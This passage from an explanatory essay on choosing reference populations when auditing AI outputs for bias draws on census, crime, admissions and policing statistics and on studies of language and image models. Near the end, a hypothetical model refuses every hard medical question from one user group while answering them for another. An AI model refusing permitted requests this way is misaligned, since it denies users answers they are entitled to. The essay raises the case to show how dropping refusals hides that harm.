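|---|---|---|
| US adults | 2.98 | +4.01 |
| Patients at a family doctor's office (estimated) | 4.58 to 5.64 | +1.35 to +2.41 |
| Members of an online survey panel | 6.38 | +0.61 |
| People starting antidepressants | 11.95 | −4.96 |

The models exaggerate depression by the first comparison and greatly understate it by the last. The last is the easiest to reject, because people needed a fairly high score to enter that group, and nothing in the profiles implied such a score. The instructions were to answer according to how likely the symptoms were in the US population, which supports using US adults. The instructions also called the person a "Standardized Patient", which could support using patients at a family doctor's office instead. That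 choice would cut the excess roughly in half.

The low-income profiles show why a reference should reflect everything in the prompt. They described someone who earned less than $35,000 a year and was on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Keough first compared them with all low-income adults, whose average is 4.25, and found an excess of 5.48 points. Adults with both characteristics average 5.52, and using them as the reference reduced the excess to 4.21, about the same as for most other groups.

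Differences between groups are less sensitive to this choice. If switching to another population raises the reference for both groups by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change. In the national survey, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults. In the simulations they scored 0.13 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who used these simulated people to study racial differences in depression would miss a real difference, whatever the correct overall level is.

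### Three references for a violent offender

A story about a crime also limits who the main character could be, but nobody has a complete list of people who commit crimes. Evaluators can use residents, people arrested, or offenders as described by victims as the reference population. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares all three for rape, robbery and assault in the United States. The victims' descriptions come from a survey of about 151,000 households.

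| Group | Residents | Offenders described by victims | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4% | 52.2% | 45.9% |
| Black | 12.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

If 20% of the violent offenders in a model's stories were Black, that share would be 7.5 points above the Black share of residents, 8.9 points below the share in victims' descriptions of offenders, and 13 points below the share in arrests. Of these three references, only victims' descriptions both cover offenders alone and don't depend on police decisions. They also include crimes that weren't reported to the police.

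The survey figures depend on what victims saw and remember. Victims gave the offender's race or ethnicity in 86% of incidents, and they often couldn't tell whether the offender was Hispanic. This may be one reason the Hispanic share of offenders is lower in the survey than among people arrested. For Black offenders, the difference between the survey and arrests is small enough to be due to chance.

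The type of crime can matter more than the choice between these two sources. In the survey, Black people were 51.1% of robbers but 23.3% of people who committed simple assault. The number of offenders also matters, since Black people were 22.2% of offenders who acted alone and 43.4% of those who acted in groups. The reference for a typical story about one attacker should therefore be 22.2%, nearly 7 points below the overall share.

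### An audit that used arrests as the reference

*Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models* (Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav, 2024) asked four models for stories about people who had committed robbery, fraud, murder, drug offences, drunk driving or vandalism. Each model wrote 100 stories per crime. The prompt told the models to mention the person's race, ethnicity, age and gender, although these "should not play a role". The reference was the FBI's 2019 arrest figures.

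Averaged across the models, the outputs differed from the arrest figures by 54% for gender and 28% for race. The largest gender differences came from models whose stories had a much higher share of female offenders than the arrest figures. In Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories, women were 96% of drunk drivers and 96% of people who committed fraud, compared with 26% and 36% of people arrested for those crimes. Women are about half of residents, so Gemini over-represents them by more than 45 percentage points even relative to the population.

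Whether Gemini produced too many or too few male murderers depends on the reference. Men were 53% of its murderers, compared with 88% of people arrested for murder and 49.5% of residents. That is 35 points too low compared with arrests and 3.5 points too high compared with residents. Despite its faults, the arrest figure is much closer to the population the prompt describes, because only an enormous error in policing could turn an even split into 88%.

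The choice of reference also matters for race. Black people were 51.2% of those arrested for murder in the FBI's table *Arrests by Race and Ethnicity, 2019*. Their share in GPT-4o's output was about 18%, which is 33.2 points lower than their share of those arrests but still higher than their share of residents.

Mirza and colleagues suggest that efforts to reduce bias may have overcorrected and produced too many White offenders. They report this problem in most of the models, but are inconsistent about whether Gemini is one of them. By calling it overcorrection, they also assume that offenders in model outputs should match each group's share of arrests. A police academy generating practice cases might want that, but a novelist has no obvious reason to match arrest data.

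The victim survey could test this conclusion for robbery, but not for the other five crimes. Beck's figures cover only nonfatal violence, and no victim survey can cover murder. Drug offences are the hardest to test because there is usually no victim to describe the offender, and arrests depend heavily on where police look for drugs. If a model's drug offenders differ from the people police arrest, the arrest figures can't show which group is less like the people who actually commit drug offences.

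## Using the training data as the reference

A model amplifies a bias when an imbalance is larger in its outputs than in its training data. For example, women might be 30% of the engineers in the data but 22% of the engineers the model invents. This comparison measures how the model changed the imbalance in its data, not how many real engineers are women.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared US labour statistics with Dolma, the public text collection used to train the language model OLMo 7B. Across 220 occupations, women were under-represented in the text. A model that reproduced Dolma's proportions exactly would therefore under-represent women relative to the labour statistics without amplifying the bias in its training data.

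One common formula measures how far each share of women is from an even split:

amplification = |output share − 50| − |training share − 50|

For the engineers above, this is 28 − 20, or 8 points. Thaler and colleagues instead subtract women's share of the training data from their share of the outputs, and call any positive result amplification. The two formulas can give opposite results. If women make up 30% of the data and 40% of the outputs, the first formula gives −10, a reduction in bias, while Thaler and colleagues' gives +10.

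The first formula also fails when the majority group changes. Like total variation distance, it ignores direction, so a model scores zero if its training data is 30% women and its outputs are 70% women.

### Two kinds of caption

Suppose an image generator's training data include 1,000 captioned pictures of engineers. Half the captions state the engineer's gender, as in "a female engineer inspects a bridge". An evaluator asks the model for "a photo of an engineer" many times, and 22% of the generated pictures show women.

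| Captions | Pictures | Pictures of women | Women's share | Gap for the model at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | −18 points |
| With gender stated | 500 | 300 | 60% | −38 points |
| Without gender stated | 500 | 100 | 20% | +2 points |

The share of women in the model's outputs seems to be little more than half the share in all the captions, but slightly higher than the share in captions that resemble the prompt.

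The captions without gender are the better reference because the model learns which pictures go with which words. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so a model that had learned the data perfectly would respond with 20% women. The 40% figure also depends on how often captions mention gender. If 80% of them did, and the share of women within each group stayed the same, women would be 52% of all the pictures. The gap would grow to −30 points, even though the model should respond to the prompt in the same way.

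In this example, the captions state gender for 75% of the women but only 33% of the men. Real captions have a similar pattern.

### How most of the amplification in Stable Diffusion disappeared

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied the image generator Stable Diffusion and LAION, the collection of captioned web images used to train it. For each of 62 occupations, they randomly selected 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name. They also generated 500 images of each occupation from each of four prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "A photo of the face of a dentist".

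To count images by gender, they kept only those with a single face. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to compare each one with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". They dropped any image that CLIP classified with less than 90% confidence. Seven people labelled 200 of the images by hand, and CLIP's label matched the majority's on 98% of them.

By this method, the generated images were on average 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images. But 59.5% of the captions stated gender through a word, pronoun or name, including 68% of those for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, so leaving out the captions that stated gender would lower their share to about 9%. Across all occupations, using only captions that didn't state gender reduced the amplification to 8.66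 points.

The captions differed from the prompts in other ways too. In the captions, "president" could mean the head of a company or a basketball team, but the model produced images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used sentence-similarity software to replace the random captions with the 500 most similar to each prompt. That alone reduced the estimate to 6.76 points, and combining it with the removal of gendered captions reduced it to 4.35.

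Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The amplification almost disappeared, at 0.68 points, but this figure understates it because some captions specify gender, such as those that mention a female mechanic, and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify gender, the estimated amplification was 2.05 points. It was 2.49 when they paraphrased those captions first, so the model probably wasn't just recalling captions it had memorised.

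| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Random, without gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar to the prompt, without gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Random | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| Random, without gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

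The remaining 4.35 points varied a lot by prompt. The estimate was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, the portrait prompt gave 9.4% women and a prompt about an attorney at work gave 65.1%, compared with 29.2% in the random training images. An evaluator who used only one of these two prompts could have reported a large excess of either men or women.

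These averages also leave out occupations where the majority gender differed between the training and generated images, because the formula doesn't work for them. This happened with all four prompts for nine occupations. Women were 65.2% of supervisors in the random training images, but no more than 18.3% in the images generated with any prompt. Better-matched captions might explain some of that difference, but we can't tell from the averages. The study is strong evidence that mismatched captions inflated the first estimate, but weaker evidence that Stable Diffusion hardly changes the gender balance of its training data.

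A user who asks for a mechanic still gets very few images of women, whichever captions the evaluator chooses. But the correction helps developers decide what to fix. If the model copies an imbalance in its training data, they need to change the images or captions. If it exaggerates the imbalance, they should look at how they train the model or generate images from it.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied the link between data and outputs on a much larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used software to label the perceived gender of people throughout a 400-million-image version of LAION, then generated images for thousands of words such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Across these words, women's share of the training images explained about 64% of the variation in their share of Stable Diffusion's images.

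That figure measures how well a straight line predicts the outputs, not whether the model amplifies imbalances. Suppose a model turned 40% women into 30% and 30% women into 10%, doubling every distance from an even split. A straight line would predict these outputs perfectly, even though the model amplified every imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues also counted captions that state gender, so their training shares may have the same problem as Seshadri and colleagues' first estimate.

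### Finding comparable text

The same reasoning applies to language models, which also learn what tends to appear with particular words. A prompt for a story about an engineer doesn't specify the engineer's gender, but much of the training text about engineers has already stated it.

Finding the comparable part of the data is harder with text, though. A picture usually shows a person's apparent gender even if the caption doesn't mention it, but a passage with no gendered words has no gender to count. One solution is to find passages where the occupation comes before any gendered word, and count the gender that follows. "The engineer opened her laptop" would qualify, because a model continuing "The engineer opened" has seen the occupation but no gendered word, just as it has when answering the prompt. "The woman worked as an engineer" would not qualify, because the gendered word comes first.

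Thaler and colleagues didn't separate the text in this way. They took 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation, so "She thanked the mechanic" would count towards female mechanics. For the outputs, they classified whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Women's share of OLMo 7B's outputs was 8.52 points lower than their share of the training text. The researchers interpret this as the model worsening women's under-representation. They may be right, but the different counting rules could account for some of the gap.

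Text without pronouns can still hint at gender. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) scores words by how much more strongly they are associated with "she" than with "he" in the Pile, another public training set. A word is more strongly associated with a pronoun the more often the two appear in the same ten-word stretch, relative to chance. An evaluator could use these scores to leave out passages that strongly suggest one gender before stating it.

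### What each training stage changed

Chatbots learn from several datasets in turn, and each could serve as the reference. Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3, whose developers published the training data and resulting model for each stage. The researchers asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying gender, and collected 2,400 stories per stage. Another model then inferred each character's gender.

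They measured the change in the odds of a woman (the number of women divided by the number of men). The last column of the table shows what their results would mean for a job in which 50% of the people the base model wrote were women.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | Women, if the base model wrote 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A very large collection of text | 1.00 | 50% |
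| Supervised fine-tuning | Example requests and responses | 2.31 | 70% |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 2.77 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can check | 3.14 | 76% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase. Preference training multiplied the odds by a further 1.20 and reinforcement learning by 1.13, but the margins of error for the three later stages overlap heavily, so these smaller increases are less certain. Gadhia and colleagues trace the stereotypes to the base model. The later stages made women more common across occupations, but carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

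The base model overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics, and the gap grew with each training stage, except in the most male-dominated jobs. To find out why, Gadhia and colleagues examined the 2.1 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones, or about 52% of all gendered words, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. They conclude that neither finding explains why the odds more than doubled.

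That conclusion calls for caution. The researchers labelled occupations in the users' requests, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches a model to write the responses. A closer reference would be the responses to requests for a story about a worker of unstated gender. The base model also got a differently worded prompt, because it hadn't learned to follow instructions, so some of the first increase may come from the wording. And the study didn't count gender in the base model's training text, so it can't show whether that model amplified anything.

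The older OLMo 7B changed in the same direction. Thaler and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning, women's share of its outputs was 10.53 points above their share of Dolma. After preference training, the gap was 27.12 points. The fine-tuning data were still mostly male, with 39% female words, but more balanced than Dolma.

For preference training, the share of women in the data is a poor reference because the model learns from the difference between the better and worse answers. In the data for OLMo 7B, both sets of answers contained more male words than female ones, but the imbalance was 12.8% in the better answers and 20.4% in the worse ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference led the model to include more women in its writing. Such training can move the share of women in a model's outputs beyond the share in either set of answers, since it rewards moving away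 from the worse answers rather than matching the better ones.

### Missing data and sampling settings

Evaluators can rarely make these comparisons, because the companies behind the most widely used models generally don't publish their training data. Without the data, evaluators can measure how far a model's outputs differ from labour statistics, but they can't tell whether the model amplified a bias in its training data. Public datasets can also become unavailable. LAION's publishers withdrew the collection that Seshadri and colleagues used, and Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of the smaller version because many of the images were no longer online. Stable Diffusion also uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts, so some of the remaining amplification could come from CLIP's training data, which have never been public.

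Researchers can avoid the problem by training a model themselves. In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, so they could compare the model's associations between jobs and gender at many points during training with those in the text. But results from such a small model may not hold for a modern chatbot.

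Even with the right data, the result depends on the settings used to generate outputs. Image generators like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps and how strongly the image had to follow the prompt, without retraining the models. On datasets with a known imbalance, the same model could reduce the imbalance at some settings and amplify it at others. In one test with handwritten digits, each digit had a usual background colour, and the share of generated digits with their usual colour ranged from 46% to 74% depending only on the number of steps.

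With Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing the number of steps moved the share of men among lawyers from 94.9% to 98.7%. Roos and colleagues didn't call this amplification, because they hadn't worked out which LAION captions were comparable with their prompt. The 3.8-point change is nearly as large as the 4.35 points of amplification that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' study, which used 50 steps throughout. The change was measured for one occupation and a later version of the model, but it suggests that different settings could have noticeably changed that estimate.

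Language models have a similar setting called temperature. A low temperature makes likely words even more likely. If a model has to choose between "she" and "he", and has learned to choose "she" with probability *p*, then at temperature *T*:

share of "she" = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose the next word is "she" in 60% of the comparable training text, and the model has learned this exactly. It writes "she" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. An evaluator sampling at 0.2 would report 28 points of amplification, all of it caused by the temperature setting.

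Evidence from real models is mixed on how much sampling settings matter. In Gadhia and colleagues' study, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the odds of a female character by about 60%. Thaler and colleagues found that their settings made little practical difference, but they didn't try a temperature below 0.7. Evaluators should use a temperature of 1 to measure what a model learned from its data, because that setting leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. They should use the product's settings to measure what users see.

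## Deciding what to hold constant, and how Simpson's paradox can reverse a finding

An evaluator can compare all of a model's outputs with a reference at once, or make a separate comparison for each value of another variable, such as job, country or type of prompt, which statisticians call conditioning. The two approaches can disagree. In Simpson's paradox, a difference between two groups in the pooled data disappears or reverses within every subgroup. *The Insufficiency of Statistics for Detecting Racial Discrimination by Police* (Weinberger, 2023) gives an example from the winter of 2020, when a larger share of people with Covid died in Italy than in China, but the share was larger in China within every age group.

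### Admissions at Berkeley

For autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell argued that these totals were misleading. Few departments admitted significantly more of one sex than expected, and about as many of those seemed to favour women as men. After accounting for which departments people applied to, they found a small bias in favour of women.

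The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, where the pooled difference was even bigger:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
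| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The other women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, so this isn't a strict case of Simpson's paradox, which requires the difference to disappear or reverse in all six.

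To remove the effect of where people applied, an evaluator can give both sexes the same mix of departments:

adjusted rate = sum over departments of (the group's admission rate × the department's weight)

The weights add up to 1. The University of Pennsylvania calculates that if each department's weight is its share of all 4,526 applicants, the adjusted admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women. An evaluator could also take the weights from the women's applications alone, or from the men's.

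| Weights | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own applications | 45% | 30% |
| All applications | 39% | 43% |
| Women's applications | 30% | 30% |
| Men's applications | 45% | 51% |

If men had applied to the same departments as women, and each department had kept its admission rates, the university would have admitted the same share of men and women. If women had applied where men did, they would have had a clear advantage. The comparison therefore depends on which reference population supplies the weights, even when each department's admission rates stay the same. Department A accounts for nearly all of the 4-point difference in the second row. Without Department A, both adjusted rates are 33%.

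Comparing within departments makes sense if the question is whether admissions committees treated men and women alike, because each department made its own decisions. This comparison can't show whether women had equal access to graduate education. If the university had given fewer places to the fields that women preferred, women could have lost out even if every department was fair.

### The mix of neighbourhoods and the mix of prompts

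Ridgeway describes a city that is 60% nonwhite and has two neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood, the racial makeup of police stops matches that of the residents exactly, but 78% of the city's stops are of nonwhite people. This could happen if the neighbourhoods were equal in size, one was 90% nonwhite and the other 30%, and police made 80% of their stops in the first (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%). The 18-point gap between the city's stops and its population comes entirely from where police make their stops. That pattern may still be a problem, but comparing officers' choices within a neighbourhood won't reveal it.

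An evaluator auditing a language model can create the same kind of gap by accident. Suppose women are 20% of engineers and 88% of nurses in the reference population, which has three nurses for every engineer. The evaluator sends 500 prompts about engineers and 500 about nurses.

| | Women in the reference | Women in the outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Nurses | 88% | 92% | +4 points |
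| Both jobs, as prompted | 71% | 58.5% | −12.5 points |
| Both jobs, outputs reweighted | 71% | 75.25% | +4.25 points |

The model over-represents women in both jobs, yet the pooled outputs under-represent them because nurses make up three-quarters of the reference but only half of the prompts. Giving each nurse in the outputs three times the weight of each engineer makes the mix of jobs match and removes the reversal. The evaluator could also have avoided the reversal by sending 250 prompts about engineers and 750 about nurses.

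The −12.5 points are the sum of +4.25 points from the model's choices of gender and −16.75 points from the evaluator's choice of prompts, so only the +4.25 points describe the model.

This changes if the prompts specify only "a worker" and the model picks the job. Suppose it generates 500 engineers and 500 nurses. The −16.75-point gap then also reflects the model's behavior, because it generated too few nurses. Reweighting would hide the fact that a user who requested a thousand workers would get a smaller share of women than the reference population has. In that case, an evaluator should report the pooled gap, along with the gap in each job to show where it comes from.

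Conditioning can also shrink a disparity without reversing it. In New York in 2006, officers frisked 45% of the Black pedestrians they stopped and 29% of the White ones. *Analysis of Racial Disparities* reports that when RAND compared Black pedestrians with White pedestrians stopped in similar circumstances, the figures were 46% and 42%. The gap was larger than this citywide average on Staten Island, where officers frisked 29% of Black pedestrians and 20% of White pedestrians stopped in similar circumstances.

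RAND says that police practice can legitimately differ by time, place and reason for the stop. But the officer who makes the stop also writes down the reason. If officers more readily recorded suspicious behaviour when the pedestrian was Black, matching on the recorded reason would hide part of the bias.

### Three answers from the same stops

In a 2019 paper on tests for police bias, Neil and Winship used an invented population to show how much a finding depends on what the evaluator holds constant. The population has 100,000 Black people, of whom 15,000 are offenders, and 100,000 White people, of whom 10,000 are offenders. Police stop 10,000 Black people and 5,000 White people. Suppose also that police stop people only in public places, which 40,000 Black people and 20,000 White people use.

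| Reference population | Black people stopped | White people stopped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 5% | 2.00 |
| Offenders | 67% | 50% | 1.33 |
| People in public places | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |

The first two rows suggest discrimination, though the second divides all stops by the number of offenders, a flawed method discussed earlier. In the third row, police stop a quarter of the people they could have stopped, whatever their race. Neil and Winship define discrimination as different treatment of people who are similar in everything except race, and by that definition there is none here. They conclude that the comparison with offenders uses the wrong denominator.

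Weinberger agrees that the comparison with offenders can mislead but objects to how they explain it, because they treat the choice of denominator as a statistical problem, as if there were correct rates to find. Any comparison might change again once the evaluator conditions on something else, such as the time of day. Requiring people to be similar in everything except race doesn't solve this, because no dataset records everything. Weinberger argues that without assumptions about what causes what, these ratios are not evidence for or against discrimination.

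Whether to hold the use of public places constant depends on why it is correlated with race. If race doesn't affect how much people use public places, and the question is whether race affects who gets stopped, the right comparison is among people in public places. But suppose discrimination in mortgage lending pushed Black families into neighbourhoods where people spend more time on the street. Race then affects stops partly by affecting where people spend their time. Holding the use of public places constant would remove that part of the effect, and whether it should count depends on what the evaluator means by discrimination. Both accounts fit the same table, so more data of the same kind couldn't show which is right.

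Under Weinberger's conclusion, people can still use these ratios, but they must state their assumptions so that others can challenge them. They usually have some assumptions in mind already. For court cases, Weinberger proposes letting a defendant who alleges discrimination put forward a causal account, which the prosecution can answer by revealing how police chose whom to stop.

### Confounders, mediators and selection

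A confounder is a variable that influences the result and differs between groups, without being a consequence of group membership. Suppose an evaluator collects reference letters that a model wrote for real users, and the letters for women are shorter. The women applied for nursing jobs more often than the men did, and the model writes shorter letters for nursing jobs regardless of the applicant's gender. The evaluator should hold the job constant by comparing letters for the same job; otherwise, the difference between jobs looks like a difference in how the model treats men and women.

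A mediator is a step through which the group affects the result. Suppose the evaluator asks for profiles of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model chooses each person's job and salary.

| | Men | Women | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 600 | 200 | $90,000 |
| Assistants | 400 | 800 | $40,000 |
| Average salary | $70,000 | $50,000 | |

Changing the person's gender lowers the average salary by $20,000, but the difference within each job is zero. The whole effect comes from the jobs the model assigned, so an evaluator who holds the job constant will report that gender has no effect on salary. That comparison correctly shows only that the model assigns men and women the same salary for the same job.

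In the letters, the job is a confounder because the user supplied it before the model wrote anything. In the profiles, it is a mediator because the model generated it after being given the person's gender. Policing researchers often have to argue about which came first, but someone auditing a model can usually check whether a detail was in the prompt or the output. It is usually safe to hold prompt details constant, but holding constant anything the model wrote after being given the person's group may remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

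Selection is a problem when the data include only cases that passed some filter, and group membership affected which cases passed. An evaluator who uses such data is conditioning on the filter, often without realising it.

### Shootings per encounter with police

Two studies of police shootings seemed to contradict each other. A 2015 study found that, relative to population, unarmed Black people were about 3.5 times as likely as unarmed White people to be shot by police. A 2016 study by Fryer found that Black people were less likely than White people to be shot once police had encountered them.

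Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath (2018), in *Resolution of apparent paradoxes in the race-specific frequency...*, compared the two datasets in the same counties, where 13% of residents were Black. Black people were 38% of those shot in the first dataset and 46% in Fryer's. The studies therefore agreed about population and differed because Fryer also divided by encounters. The two kinds of ratio are related as follows:

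Black-to-White ratio per resident = ratio of encounters per resident × ratio of shootings per encounter

If police encounter Black people five times as often, the ratio per resident can be well above 1 while the ratio per encounter is below 1.

A low ratio per encounter doesn't show that officers treat the people they encounter equally. Ross and colleagues built a mathematical model in which every officer is more likely to shoot a Black person in an encounter, but a small number of officers also encounter Black people much more often. Here is an invented case with equal numbers of Black and White residents:

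| Officers | Encounters with Black people | Black people shot | Encounters with White people | White people shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most officers | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 10 |
| A few officers | 90,000 | 18 | 10,000 | 1 |
| All officers | 100,000 | 38 | 20,000 | 11 |

Per encounter, each of the two groups of officers shoots Black people twice as often as White people. In the pooled data, the disparity appears to reverse, with police shooting 38 Black people and 55 White people per 100,000 encounters. This happens because the smaller group of officers makes a huge number of stops that rarely become dangerous, mostly of Black people, which lowers the pooled rate for Black people. Per resident, police shoot Black people at 3.5 times the rate of White people.

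This shows that Fryer's result could occur even if every officer were biased, but it doesn't show that they are. Finding out would require encounter and shooting rates for individual officers. Ross and colleagues prefer population figures for measuring how much harm each group suffers. They accept that those figures can't show whether a disparity arises from whom police encounter or from what officers do next. Their model also doesn't assume that every difference in encounters is unjustified.

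### What police records leave out

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) makes a related argument about records of police stops, which omit everyone an officer saw but didn't stop. If officers stop White people only for serious matters but stop Black people for minor ones too, the White people in the records will on average pose a greater threat than the Black people in them.

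Suppose officers see 1,000 White people and 1,000 people from a minority. In each group, 100 are committing an assault, 200 are jaywalking and 700 are doing nothing wrong. Officers stop everyone committing an assault, but stop jaywalkers only if they belong to the minority. After a stop, they use force on 50% of assault suspects and 5% of jaywalkers, whatever their race.

| | Minority | White |
|---|---|---|
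| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People stopped | 300 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 60 | 50 |
| Force per stop | 20% | 50% |
| Force per person seen | 6% | 5% |

Officers used force on ten jaywalkers whom they would never have stopped if those people had been White, yet the stop records make officers look much harsher towards White people.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed Fryer's data on stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that assumed no racial bias in the decision to stop would attribute 10,000 handcuffings of Black and Hispanic people to bias. Their corrected estimate was about 56,000. For force of any kind against Black and Hispanic people, the share they attributed to discrimination rose from 10% to 39%. These estimates depend on how many of the stops were discriminatory, which can't be determined from the records, so they took that figure from earlier research. They also calculated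 the range of effects compatible with weaker assumptions, though they say some of these are still difficult to verify.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can sometimes measure discrimination from such records. Their condition, "subset ignorability", is roughly that officials would have treated people of different races who look alike in the records the same way if they had perceived them as the same race. Gaebler and colleagues say this may hold approximately in some settings.

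Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) respond in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that, with imperfect records, the condition holds only if separate errors happen to cancel out exactly. In their example, minority stops include both jaywalkers and assault suspects, while White stops include only assault suspects. They see no reason why officers would be equally violent towards both kinds of suspect.

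Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. Suppose the records behind the table above state the offence. Comparing only assault suspects gives a use-of-force rate of 50% for both groups, which correctly shows that officers didn't discriminate after those stops. But it misses the ten uses of force that followed from discriminatory stops. If the records don't state the offence, the comparison is between 20% and 50%, which gives the wrong answer to both questions.

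Whether the records contain enough detail depends on the setting. A prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges works largely from a written file, which a researcher may be able to read. A police officer deciding whether to use force reacts to a person's tone, movements and surroundings, most of which never reach the file, so Knox and colleagues have the stronger case for police use of force.

### Refusals and flagged outputs

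Language models sometimes refuse requests, and evaluators may drop the refusals before comparing groups. If the model refuses one group's requests more often, comparing only the remaining answers can hide that difference, just as records of police stops can hide bias in who gets stopped.

Suppose 1,000 users from Group A and 1,000 from Group B each ask a model one medical question. In each group, 600 questions are easy and 400 are hard. When the model answers, it gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but it refuses every hard question from Group A.

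| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions answered | 600 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 540 | 740 |
| Correct, out of those answered | 90% | 74% |
| Correct, out of those asked | 54% | 74% |

Users in Group A got 200 fewer correct answers, but an evaluator who dropped refusals would conclude that the model serves Group A better. Refusals are part of how the model treated these users, so they belong in the comparison. For potentially harmful advice, a refusal may be better than a wrong answer, and the evaluator should then report refusals, correct answers and wrong answers separately.

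When a model refuses to invent a character, there is no gender to count, but the evaluator can still calculate how much the refusals could change the result. If a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests for a software developer and 360 of the other 900 developers are women, women's share is 40%. Had the model answered every request, the share would have been between 36% (if all the missing developers were men) and 46% (if all were women). That whole range is below an equal split and above a workforce with 20% women. With 300 refusals and 280 women among the other 700 developers, the share is still 40%, but the range is 28% to 58%, so women could have been a minority or a majority. The range matters only if the question is what the model would have written without refusing. If the question is which characters users see, the answered requests are the right population.

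Analysing only the outputs that a safety filter flagged causes a similar problem. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts about each of two groups, and 100 texts about each are abusive. The filter flags all of the abusive texts, plus 300 harmless texts about Group A and 100 about Group B. As a result, 25% of the flagged texts about Group A are abusive, compared with 50% for Group B. An evaluator who read only the flagged texts might conclude that the model is more abusive towards Group B, even though the true rate is 1% for both. Counting flags instead would make the model look more abusive towards Group A, which has 400 flags compared with 200 for Group B.

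Also checking a random sample of the unflagged texts would fix this, so an evaluator with access to the model should save every output before filtering.

### An average that hid a loss

Pooling can hide harm in tests of accuracy too. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to show less gender bias, then tested whether the models' answers about other groups had changed. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. Half of the questions give enough information to name someone, while the rest are ambiguous and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

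The training used only questions about gender, with pairs of right and wrong answers. Afterwards, the pooled score rose for every model and every characteristic tested, including age, religion and disability. But all three models got worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about physical appearance.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Clear, before | Clear, after |
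|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 77.8 | 47.3 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 65.7 | 57.6 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5 | 80.7 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 75.6 |

Llama's scores on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 points for disability.

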